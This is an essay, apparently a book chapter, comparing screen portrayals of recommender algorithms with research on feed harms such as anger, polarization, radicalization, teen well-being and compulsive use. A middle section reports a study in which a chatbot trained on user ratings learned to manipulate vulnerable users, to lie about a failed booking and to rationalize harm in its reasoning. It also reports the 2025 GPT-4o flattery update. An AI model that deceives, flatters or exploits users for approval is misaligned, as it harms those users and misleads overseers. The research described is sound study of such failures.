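A screenwriter can use Dennett's method to judge a script without settling whether a recommender can want anything. The method is to assume that the feed wants Ben's attention and see which predictions come true.

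Some recommenders can be said to want engagement. Many users predict what these systems will do on that assumption, without reading any code. You would expect a complaint about a school to rank above a photo of a kitchen if it draws more comments, and a notification about Ana to arrive when nothing else has worked. If engineers push down one kind of bait, you would expect another kind to take its place, although much of that would be due to the people making the bait.

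Other predictions fail, at least for a ranker that scores only the next tap. Somebody who wanted Ben's attention would be patient, and would put up with three dull evenings to get seven good ones. The ranker takes the 0.5. Somebody who wanted his attention would also offer him soccer again from time to time, in case he had only been in a bad mood. A simple ranker that sees him skip soccer will just show him less of it, so it may never find out. (Engineers can add some random exploration to fix this, but then they are the ones who thought of it.)

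Expecting the feed to defend its goal would be the biggest mistake. When Facebook gave more weight to publisher quality after the 2020 election, the software did nothing to resist the change. It would have maximized anything else that someone had found a way to measure. "It wants the next tap, until somebody changes the weights" would make a poor villain, but it describes the software better than "it wants attention".

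The intentional stance works better on the planner that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained. The planner gives a left-wing user a run of right-wing articles. Saying that it shows people what they like can't explain this, but saying that it wants as many clicks as possible by the end and has worked out that this user leans left can.

### When the system says "I"

Unlike a feed, which arranges what other people have written, a chatbot writes its own replies in the first person and usually has a name and a manner. Companies can also train it on users' approval, which gives it the same kind of incentive as a feed.

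In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Meta had already trained the chatbot to be safe, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, it learned to tell users that a trip had been booked when the booking had failed with an error they couldn't see.

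The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. Training rewarded this because it pleased the most users. If two out of 100 users are vulnerable, sound advice for everyone pleases 98 and harmful encouragement for everyone pleases two, while giving each group the response it prefers pleases all 100.

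These conversations lasted for a single reply, so the chatbot had no later turns to plan for. Russell's mechanism requires a system that changes people for later gain, but this one only had to detect which people were already easy to exploit. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

They also tried to prevent the damage. Mixing in examples of safe behavior, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of going, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The intentional stance works well here, because anyone who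 assumed that the chatbot wanted a thumbs-up would have expected it to look for another way to get one.

The study used only simulated users, who may be easier to fool than real people. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if a small minority of real users would give such feedback. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

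OpenAI provided a public example on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of it lavishly praising terrible ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the A/B tests had looked good and OpenAI released the update.

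That failure was relatively easy to catch because the model flattered so many people that they could compare their experiences. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, the rest would have had nothing to post about.

Williams and colleagues also had their therapy chatbot write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying, which is about as close as anyone has come to a real transcript from the control room. The chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even while it wrote about manipulating him. It sounds more like Eamon Bailey in *The Circle* than the three men, who don't pretend to care about Ben's welfare.

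However, other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers suspect that their model had learned to rationalize whatever training had rewarded. The character's own account of its motives is therefore a poor guide to its behavior. A traveler who remembers the thumbs-up button will check whether the booking system is working, rather than take the remark about New York as friendly concern and check the forecast.

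## 2021 to 2023: Al-G Rhythm and Mrs. Davis make the algorithm a comic character

Disney's animated comedy *Ralph Breaks the Internet* (2018) made a video site's algorithm a likable character two years before *The Social Dilemma* portrayed an algorithm as three men in a control room. The Disney film shows websites as buildings and software as people. Yesss, voiced by Taraji P. Henson, is the head algorithm of BuzzzTube, a parody of YouTube, and decides which videos trend.

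Ralph, the villain of an old arcade game, needs $27,001 within a day because he and his friend Vanellope have bid against each other on eBay without understanding how auctions work. Yesss dismisses him until she recognizes him from a clip in which a leaf blower inflates his face. BuzzzTube's viewers give clips hearts, which convert into money, so Ralph copies whatever is already popular, including screaming goats and hot peppers, while Yesss sends out pop-up ads to find him viewers.

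This is a pretty accurate picture of a creator chasing a metric. But Yesss spots hits by taste, as a magazine editor might, so a child would learn nothing from her about prediction. She is also kinder than her job requires. When Ralph wanders into a room full of cruel comments about himself, she consoles him and tells him never to read the comments, whereas a ranking algorithm that weighted comments heavily would count every insult in his favor.

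### An algorithm that wants applause

*Space Jam: A New Legacy* (2021), a sequel to the 1996 film about basketball and Looney Tunes, made its algorithm the villain. Al-G Rhythm (Don Cheadle) rules the Serververse, a digital universe stocked with Warner Bros. characters. He wants to launch a technology called Warner 3000, which Den of Geek's review describes as an algorithm for creating film ideas. He does not rank a feed as a recommendation algorithm would. The Film Stage connected the film to an early 2020 story that Warner Bros. would use AI to help choose its films.

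LeBron James, playing himself, turns down a pitch to put a digital copy of him into the studio's franchises. Angered, Al-G sucks James and his son Dom into the servers, befriends Dom, steals the boy's video game, and forces James to play a basketball match for everyone's freedom in front of spectators Al-G has abducted from the real world.

Al-G complains, "No one knows who I am or what I do." Clayton (2021), in *‘Space Jam’*, a column for the National Catholic Reporter, asks why an algorithm would want respect. Cheadle's interviews suggest an answer. He told Gray, in *Don Cheadle on playing a villain in Space Jam*, that he approached the part by "thinking about it in terms of human", and that he and the director, Malcolm D. Lee, kept discussing what this AI wants. In Bossip's *Don Cheadle Talks “Space Jam”*, he says that Al-G does all the work while the people he puts in front get the credit.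 This is a sensible way to prepare a role, but it gives Al-G the grievance of an overlooked producer.

The plot of *Space Jam: A New Legacy* depends on Al-G Rhythm wanting more than successful films. Software designed only to pick successful films would respond to LeBron James's refusal by inviting another athlete. Suppose a film with James is expected to earn $400 million and there is a 50% chance he agrees, so the idea is worth $200 million. A film with another athlete would earn $250 million, with a 60% chance of agreement, so that idea is worth $150 million. Once James refuses, his film is worth nothing and the other athlete's becomes the best option.

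Some critics saw a more commercial motive. Little White Lies' *Space Jam* review calls Al-G "effectively WB personified". In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Space Jam’* (2021), the reviewer describes a desperate corporate entity that traps James in a scheme to conquer digital entertainment, then asks whether this is the film's plot or its origins. On this reading, Al-G shares Warner Bros.' aim of putting a star next to every brand it owns. That motive explains his sales pitch but not the kidnapping of James, which he carries out because his feelings are hurt.

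The film shows a proxy only in the basketball game. Dom's game awards "style points" for spectacular moves, sometimes dozens at a time. James drills his team of cartoon animals in the fundamentals and is losing 1,039 to 37 at halftime. Then he lets them play pranks, and they take the lead. They stop trying to play good basketball and start doing what the scoring rewards, much as creators do when they learn what a feed measures.

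### Quests, wings and main characters

*Mrs. Davis* (2023), an eight-episode series on the streaming service Peacock, has the most carefully constructed algorithm of the three. Its creators, Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, had the idea in early 2020, while talking on the phone and walking their dogs. Hernandez wished for an app that would just tell them what to do. Lindelof wanted one too but wouldn't have trusted it, because every app on his phone was there to sell him things, as he recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *The creators of ‘Mrs. Davis’ have a radical idea for AI* (2023).

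In *Mrs. Davis*, most of the world talks to an app through an earpiece. The app has apparently ended war and famine. Americans call it Mrs. Davis, and people elsewhere call it Mum, Madonna or Mamá. To speak to someone without an earpiece, it has a nearby user repeat its words.

Sister Simone (Betty Gilpin), a nun who lives near Reno, won't use the app and corrects anyone who calls it "she". One of the rebels fighting the app makes a similar objection: "Nobody calls Facebook 'Doug'!" The New Republic's *Mrs. Davis Is Weirder Than Anything AI Could Dream Up* argues that, to Simone, treating software as a person is the great sin of her time.

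Users carry out tasks to earn "wings", which appear on their backs when someone looks at them through the app. One man uses a giant magnifying glass to blow up a truck full of strawberry jam, which bankrupts Simone's abbey. He has nothing against nuns and just wants his wings. Users can instead get wings at once by agreeing to die on a set "expiration date". Simone's ex-boyfriend Wiley has made this agreement.

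Mrs. Davis offers to shut itself down if Simone finds and destroys the Holy Grail. She accepts, and the search takes her to the Vatican and into the stomach of a whale. Along the way she learns that Mrs. Davis often sets quests and picks "main characters", such as a nun who hates the app, to keep its users engrossed. The Los Angeles Times columnist, who called Mrs. Davis "more TikTok than SkyNet", explains that it often uses the Grail because the story turns up often in its data.

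### How a slogan became a quest

In the last episode, Simone tracks down Joy, the programmer who wrote the original code. Joy had designed an app to encourage people to help one another and pitched it to the sports bar chain Buffalo Wild Wings, which turned it down. She then removed the company's details and posted the code online for anyone to use, and it grew into Mrs. Davis, according to Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained*.

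Joy had uploaded the first page of the employee handbook, which reads "100% customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail", and she left it in. She tells Simone that the code worked out it could never satisfy everyone, so it is trying to get rid of the Grail. Simone says, "This is so dumb," and Joy agrees that algorithms are "super dumb", in dialogue quoted in *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show* (Johnston, 2023).

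In the handbook, the sentence means that complete satisfaction is a goal worth striving for, but the code treats satisfaction and a particular cup as the same thing. If four billion people use the app and one is unhappy, 99.999999975% are satisfied. That would be an excellent result for a restaurant, but it is still short of 100%, so the code seeks the cup.

Real programs have avoided failure in equally unhelpful ways. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program to play old Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused.

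Other features of the app have the same source. The wings were chicken wings, the expiration dates come from coupons, and users get a birthday gift because the restaurant gives its customers one. According to Connolly in *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings*, Lindelof and Hernandez chose the company after seeing its ads during sports broadcasts, and its executives let the writers study the real handbook. The writers kept trying to work in blue cheese but decided it would give the ending away. Hernandez told SYFY Wire in *The Buffalo Wild Wings Connection Explained in Mrs. Davis* that this wasn't product placement. They had used the name as a placeholder and never expected the company to agree.

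The misread slogan is the funniest part of the explanation, but it is also the part that least resembles how a feed works. Engineers give a ranker its objective as numbers, so there is no idiom to misinterpret. A restaurant setting up a chatbot today might well give it the handbook, but the chatbot would interpret "Holy Grail" as a figure of speech.

Mrs. Davis's pursuit of user satisfaction is closer to how real software behaves. Simone's mother, Celeste, believes her husband faked his death and that Simone helped him. She shows Mrs. Davis photos of him taken by a cash machine days after he supposedly died, and asks if she is right. The app knows Simone had no part in it but tells Celeste what she already believes, because she won't accept the truth. OpenAI's 2025 chatbot update made a similar mistake by flattering users. Gilpin told Connolly that Mrs. Davis is "just a robot puppy" that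 wants to make people happy and tell them what they want to hear.

### Would a different job change the story?

One way to compare these characters is by whether their motives come from their objectives or from human feelings that the writers added. One test is to imagine each algorithm with a different job and see how much of the story would stay the same.

| | Its job | What it does | What it would do with a different job |
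|---|---|---|---|
| Yesss | Choose videos that will earn hearts | Promotes Ralph's imitations and consoles him | Promote other videos, but still console him |
| Al-G Rhythm | Create film ideas for a studio | Kidnaps a star who turned him down | Kidnap the star anyway |
| Mrs. Davis | Satisfy every customer | Sets quests, tells comforting lies and seeks the Grail | Leave the Grail alone and have little reason to lie to Celeste |

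Yesss passes the test only in the scenes where she is doing her job, not in those where she is being nice. Al-G fails it throughout, because he would still want to be famous if Warner Bros. had built him to set ticket prices.

Until the ending, Mrs. Davis behaves like software designed to satisfy its users. After Simone destroys the Grail, the app asks her whether protecting people from pain isn't every mother's purpose. She answers that nobody can avoid pain, and that the app's job is to help people when they feel it. Connolly reports that she shuts it down because an app designed to satisfy people, without caring about them, isn't worth saving. It accepts her decision, apparently because it trusts its harshest critic to judge it fairly. Billions of people lose the service, and some are soon crashing their cars and leaving their shopping in parking lots. Software designed to satisfy its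 users would be unlikely to abandon them all to please one nun. A program that only minimized the number of unhappy users might shut itself down, since it would then have none, but nobody in the series suggests this. The writers gave the app a mother's feelings because the ending needed a mother who could let go.

Even so, Mrs. Davis shows that personifying an engagement-driven algorithm doesn't have to misdescribe it. The algorithm has a name, a manner and a voice borrowed from whoever is standing nearby, but for most of the series its behavior still follows from what it is trying to maximize, so Simone can lose her home without anyone hating her. Lindelof could write this character and still tell the Los Angeles Times that ChatGPT "doesn't want anything". Al-G does misdescribe such a system, because his vanity, rather than his objective, explains almost everything he does.

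Mrs. Davis still misrepresents real feeds in other ways. Unlike a ranker, the algorithm understands what people tell it and takes a close interest in one nun. The series also never explains how the algorithm measures satisfaction. A real app would have to count something, perhaps star ratings or return visits.

The app has no owner either. Lindelof told Connolly that corporations always create these algorithms "in order to sell us something", and Hernandez told SYFY Wire that she liked finding a company behind the app where viewers expected a powerful figure. But in the show the company rejected the app, and nobody seems to profit from it. The mistake happened once, by accident, years before the story starts, whereas at a real platform somebody sees the latest figures and decides whether to keep the objective.

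### Whether the jokes make it harmless

Viewers who have laughed at an algorithm may decide they have nothing to worry about. Johnston, who loved the finale, came close to this conclusion, writing that the silly explanation delivers the show's message about "why AI isn't the looming threat people think it is".

In TVLine's *Mrs. Davis Director Breaks Down That Finale Reveal* (2023), Owen Harris, who directed the finale, says that half the world has put its faith in something built to sell chicken wings, and that this should make people think about how readily they trust technology. The Angelus News review raises the same concern, finding the algorithm's origin ridiculous but plausible and asking, "We're putting our trust in this?"

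Harris and the Angelus reviewer have the better argument, because a stupid objective can do as much damage as a sinister one. Collins (2023), in *“Mrs. Davis” thoughts, Season One, Episode Eight*, welcomed the line about dumb algorithms for a different reason. He thought AI programs were moronic and made pictures of people with 17 fingers. That description soon became outdated, but Joy's point doesn't depend on it. The silly instruction is dangerous because Mrs. Davis is clever enough to run the world.

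Collins also complained that the show offers little insight beyond that line. Tallerico found that the series raises ideas and then drifts to the next one. They have a point, and the structure makes the problem worse. Viewers can reasonably suspect a mastermind for seven episodes, or about six hours, so anyone who stops before the finale leaves with the wrong explanation.

The objection is strongest when a comedy takes back the harm it has shown. Wiley reports for his expiration at a pyramid in the desert and learns that he must die on an enormous roller coaster, based on a real 2010 design for a ride that would kill its passengers by starving their brains of oxygen. He rides it, survives, and comes out a better man. The expiration dates were a trick to make people value their lives. *Space Jam* similarly sends its abducted spectators home unhurt.

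Cheadle told Esquire Middle East that viewers could think about surrendering their autonomy to AI if they wanted to, "but it's not required". Clayton was troubled by how casually everyone in the film treats a godlike algorithm. He also noticed that James and his team win by using a bug that crashes Al-G's game, rather than by beating him at it.

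## 2021 to 2026: What studies of real feeds say about the harms on screen

Screenwriters can choose how much harm an algorithm does, whether in a comedy or in the acted scenes of a documentary. In film, television and fiction, feeds and scores reward anger, radicalize a boy, make a girl miserable and keep people on their phones longer than they want. Researchers have tested some of these harms on real users, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

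Outsiders had little evidence until September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on misinformation, copied thousands of pages before leaving the company that spring. She gave them to the newspaper, regulators and Congress.

### Thirty points for a comment

The documents include the numbers behind Facebook's 2018 change to News Feed. Engineers had built a measure called "meaningful social interactions" and ranked posts so as to raise it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, list the points for each action:

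| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, or reshare with text | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Another account of the documents, on the website of the California television station KEYT, mostly matches the Journal's, but it lists 15 points for accepting an event invitation instead of 30.

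In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about how its ranking system affected publishers. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it. If Facebook counted them all as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

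For about three years, Facebook's formula gave an angry reaction more weight than a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that an angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four from 2018, one and a half in 2020, and zero from September of that year.

The formula gave all five new emoji equal weight, though, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline for that reason. The totals support Techdirt. In a typical week, users clicked the angry face 429 million times and the "love" emoji 11 billion times. At four points each, that is 1.7 billion points for anger and 44 billion for love.

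Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on health misinformation and low-quality political news. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to tap the angry face on things they disliked, which would have brought them more of the same. Staff proposed in 2019 to cut the weight of angry reactions in the feed's ranking, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. When it later set the weight to zero, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they used Facebook just as much as before.

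Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few posts reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. The three men at a console who portray the algorithm on screen would probably have noticed the problem.

Politicians also adapted to the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and parties that have become more negative have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. But Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and Peretti had described the same incentive in a different business.

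### Angrier posts, measured from outside

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed 806 users in February 2023 with what they would have seen in a chronological feed. Staff memos can't provide that comparison. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two lists and asked the person to rate every tweet.

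The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the other list, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average tweet it selected was angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the other list. For political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 77%. The algorithm also selected more attacks on the other side, and the tweets it selected left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

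Users liked the algorithm's list very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less. When the researchers reranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the anger fell, but this mostly removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common, so people don't seem to object to hostility in general.

The study covered only February 11 to 27, an unusual period when Twitter's engineers were reportedly multiplying the scores of Musk's posts. Still, its results agree with Facebook's own findings, and the on-screen claim that feeds ranked by engagement tend to promote anger is well supported.

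### Whether angrier feeds make people angrier

Seeing a furious post doesn't necessarily change how people feel about supporters of the other party. Political scientists call hostility toward the other party affective polarization, and they often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate supporters of each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

During the 2020 US election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Another experiment, described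 in Iyer's (2023) *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, removed reshared posts. None of the three experiments detected a change in polarization. The reshare result is awkward for Facebook's critics because the company's own staff had worried so much about reshares.

There are reasons not to take these results as proof that the algorithm is harmless. The academics controlled the analysis, but the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Meta had set the agenda. Part of the experiment coincided with Facebook's emergency ranking changes after the election, so people in the comparison group weren't always seeing the usual feed. Switching to a chronological feed also had mixed effects on what people saw. According to Iyer, it nearly halved uncivil content on Facebook but raised content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

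In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile political posts X users saw. Their browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. If a post expressed at least four, the extension moved it far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted extra posts of this kind. After a week, users shown fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party than their comparison group, and users shown more felt about 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

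*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the final paper, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. It too reported a shift of about two degrees each way, according to Northeastern University. In the earlier version, moving hostile posts down also made people about 5 points out of 100 less angry while they scrolled, and adding them made people about 5 points angrier, but the difference had gone by the final survey. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, and moving them down didn't measurably reduce likes, reposts or time on X, though a larger study might find a small reduction.

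The most informative experiment may be the one that switched X's algorithm on for some users and off for others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid users in the summer of 2023 to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed. Among people used to the ranked feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on their politics, much as on Facebook. But switching it on for people used to the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 41% of those switched to the ranked feed had a negative opinion of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

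The researchers propose that the algorithm promoted conservative activists, some users followed them, and those users would keep seeing the activists' posts after leaving the ranked feed. If so, an experiment that only switches a feed off can find no effect even when the feed has changed people. The explanation isn't certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

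*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X, three from a competition and two chosen by the researchers. On average, the methods narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by 1.5 degrees, partly because people became less warm toward their own. One of the two most effective methods demoted insults and outrage and promoted compassion and curiosity. The other added posts from reputable news outlets, which made people less polarized and slightly less happy with their feeds but didn't detectably improve their knowledge of the news.

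| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order | More than 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
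| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

Researchers often express these effects as years of change in polarization. Affective polarization in the US has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a drop of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of it. The change is still small for any one person. Someone who rates their own party at 80 degrees and the other at 30 would go from a gap of 50 degrees to one of 48.5. The experiments support the idea that a feed can shift many people slightly, but not that it can turn an ordinary user into a zealot within weeks.

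### Ben's rabbit hole

In *The Social Dilemma*, the feed leads Ben to videos from the Extreme Center, and the videos then change him. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately, and mostly on YouTube.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) collects audits of the first step with conflicting results. Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and found that YouTube favored mainstream and neutral ones. Another audit found that following recommendations tended to lead from sad videos to happier ones. A third found a filter bubble, in which people mostly get material that fits their existing views, and the effect was strongest for right-leaning users.

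Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers imitate a viewer. Ledwich and Zaitsev collected recommendations without logging in, so they couldn't see what YouTube shows someone with Ben's history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) used 100,000 automated accounts, each with its own viewing history. In the version published in 2023, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues reported that recommendations tended to match an account's politics and that this tendency grew as right-leaning accounts kept watching, but that the videos didn't become meaningfully more extreme. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting QAnon, supplied at most 2.5% of recommendations, but more than a third of the accounts got at least one of these recommendations.

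Unlike automated accounts, people don't just watch whatever comes next, so Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave programs the viewing histories of real people, then had them follow only YouTube's recommendations. The programs ended up watching less partisan videos than the people whose histories they had copied. When programs with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video also became moderate after about 30 videos. Ben's feed might have recovered if he had watched something else for a few evenings.

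Milli and colleagues cite several studies in which viewers reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. That suggests many of these viewers already wanted the material, whereas the three men create Ben's interest in it.

Most of this evidence dates from after January 2019, when YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos. Guillaume Chaslot, who describes the rabbit holes in the film, left Google in 2013. He may be right about an earlier system, but nobody outside the company can audit it now.

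For the second step, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they offered some viewers balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about policies such as gun control. But people used the site only briefly, so the experiments don't show the effect of watching for weeks, as Ben does.

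The closest parallel to Ben in a field experiment is probably a group in the study by Gauthier and colleagues. Of the people who switched to X's ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. This is a real change in what they had chosen to see, but a much smaller change than Ben's, which ends with his arrest at a rally.

Ben's story exaggerates what usually happens to viewers, but whether it happens occasionally remains untested. If one viewer in 10,000 went the way he does, an experiment with 9,000 people would be likely to include only about one, too few to show up in an average, while the same rate among two billion users would mean 200,000 people.

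### Isla and the mirror

In the film, Ben's younger sister is hurt by a comment on her selfie that makes fun of her ears. Instagram makes this kind of cruelty between people easier, but it doesn't depend much on ranking. Most research on teenagers is also limited as evidence about feeds, because it measures the effects of social media as a whole.

The best-known evidence from Haugen's documents is an Instagram slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that for 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The survey measured what girls believed about Instagram's effect on them and had no comparison group.

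The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent development, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for such large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. She thinks unhappy teenagers may simply use these platforms more, or differently.

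Researchers disagree partly about which figures to use. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that this figure combines television with Instagram and boys with girls. They put the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at up to about 0.2, which would account for 4% of the differences in girls' mental health, though neither percentage establishes causation.

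Experiments can test whether social media causes harm, but researchers disagree about their results too. Christopher Ferguson pooled more than two dozen experiments in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed very short experiments, in which people who give up social media may feel worse at first, with longer ones, in which they tend to feel better.

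Two stronger studies find harm, though not to people of Isla's age. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Most of this expansion happened before Facebook had a News Feed, so engagement ranking can't be the main explanation.

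In the other study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues offered some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users money to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election, while the rest deactivated theirs for one week. They reported in 2025 that the longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram benefit seemed to come mainly from women under 25, as Haidt would have predicted.

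There is reasonable evidence that social media makes some young women a little unhappier on average, but researchers still dispute whether it can explain a national trend. No public study has yet tested the narrower claim that ranking posts by engagement makes an 11-year-old girl unhappier. Gauthier and Stray found no effect of ranking on well-being, but their participants were adults.

### The phone in the container

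Ben can't last a week without his phone, and experiments have found that ranking does keep people on platforms longer. Guess and colleagues found that people on chronological feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. Iyer notes that the chronological group also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so people who leave one company's algorithm may move to another's. On X, switching on the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations.

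Whether people use an app more than they want to is a better test of being unable to stop than how long they spend on it. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) paid some Americans to cut their use of social media for a few weeks and gave others a tool for limiting their future screen time. The paid group kept using social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. Many of those with the tool set limits and used their phones less. From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

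This supports the basic claim that people use feeds compulsively, though they apparently meant to spend most of each hour that way. It doesn't show that software produces the habit by choosing the best moment to send a notification about a former girlfriend. A company could test that by withholding such notifications from some users at random. Companies probably have, but outsiders haven't seen the results.

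The control room also makes the companies look more competent than they are. On average, the new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's own ranking had already been the best possible at holding attention, academics trying to make people less hostile shouldn't have been able to increase active time there.

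### What a few months can't show

All the field experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's alone. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the experiments can't measure one of the main ways a feed could do harm, which is by changing what everyone sees at once.

The Polish party's posts went from 50% negative to 80%. If ranking also slightly favored the negative ones, they might make up 85% of what its supporters see from it. Switching one supporter to a chronological feed would cut that share to 80%, so an experiment would report an effect of 5 points. If the company changed the ranking for everybody and the party went back to its old habits, the share would fall to 50%, a drop of 35 points. The experiment would miss 30 of those points because the party would still be writing for the millions of people outside the experiment.

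Stray and colleagues expect their methods would work better if a platform adopted them, both for this reason and because their extension couldn't change feeds on phones. That is plausible but unproven, and creators might find a way to game compassion as well.

Slow effects are also hard to detect because they are small over the length of an experiment. Even if feeds caused the whole yearly rise of 0.6 degrees in affective polarization, which they can't have because the rise began decades before Facebook, removing the cause for three months would make a difference of only about 0.15 degrees. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, one of the largest, could detect a change as small as 0.019 standard deviations. Even if a standard deviation were only 20 degrees, that would be 0.38 degrees, more than twice the expected difference. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't capture the cumulative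 effects of years on Facebook, though they found no sign that people who had joined earlier responded differently.

For teenagers, quitting social media may have the opposite effect when a whole group does it than when one person does. A girl who gives up Instagram while her friends stay on it loses touch with them, so an experiment might find that quitting made her lonelier. If her whole class quit, she wouldn't be left out. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 college students about this in 2023. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included.

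## 2020 to 2026: What a human face on an algorithm does to an audience

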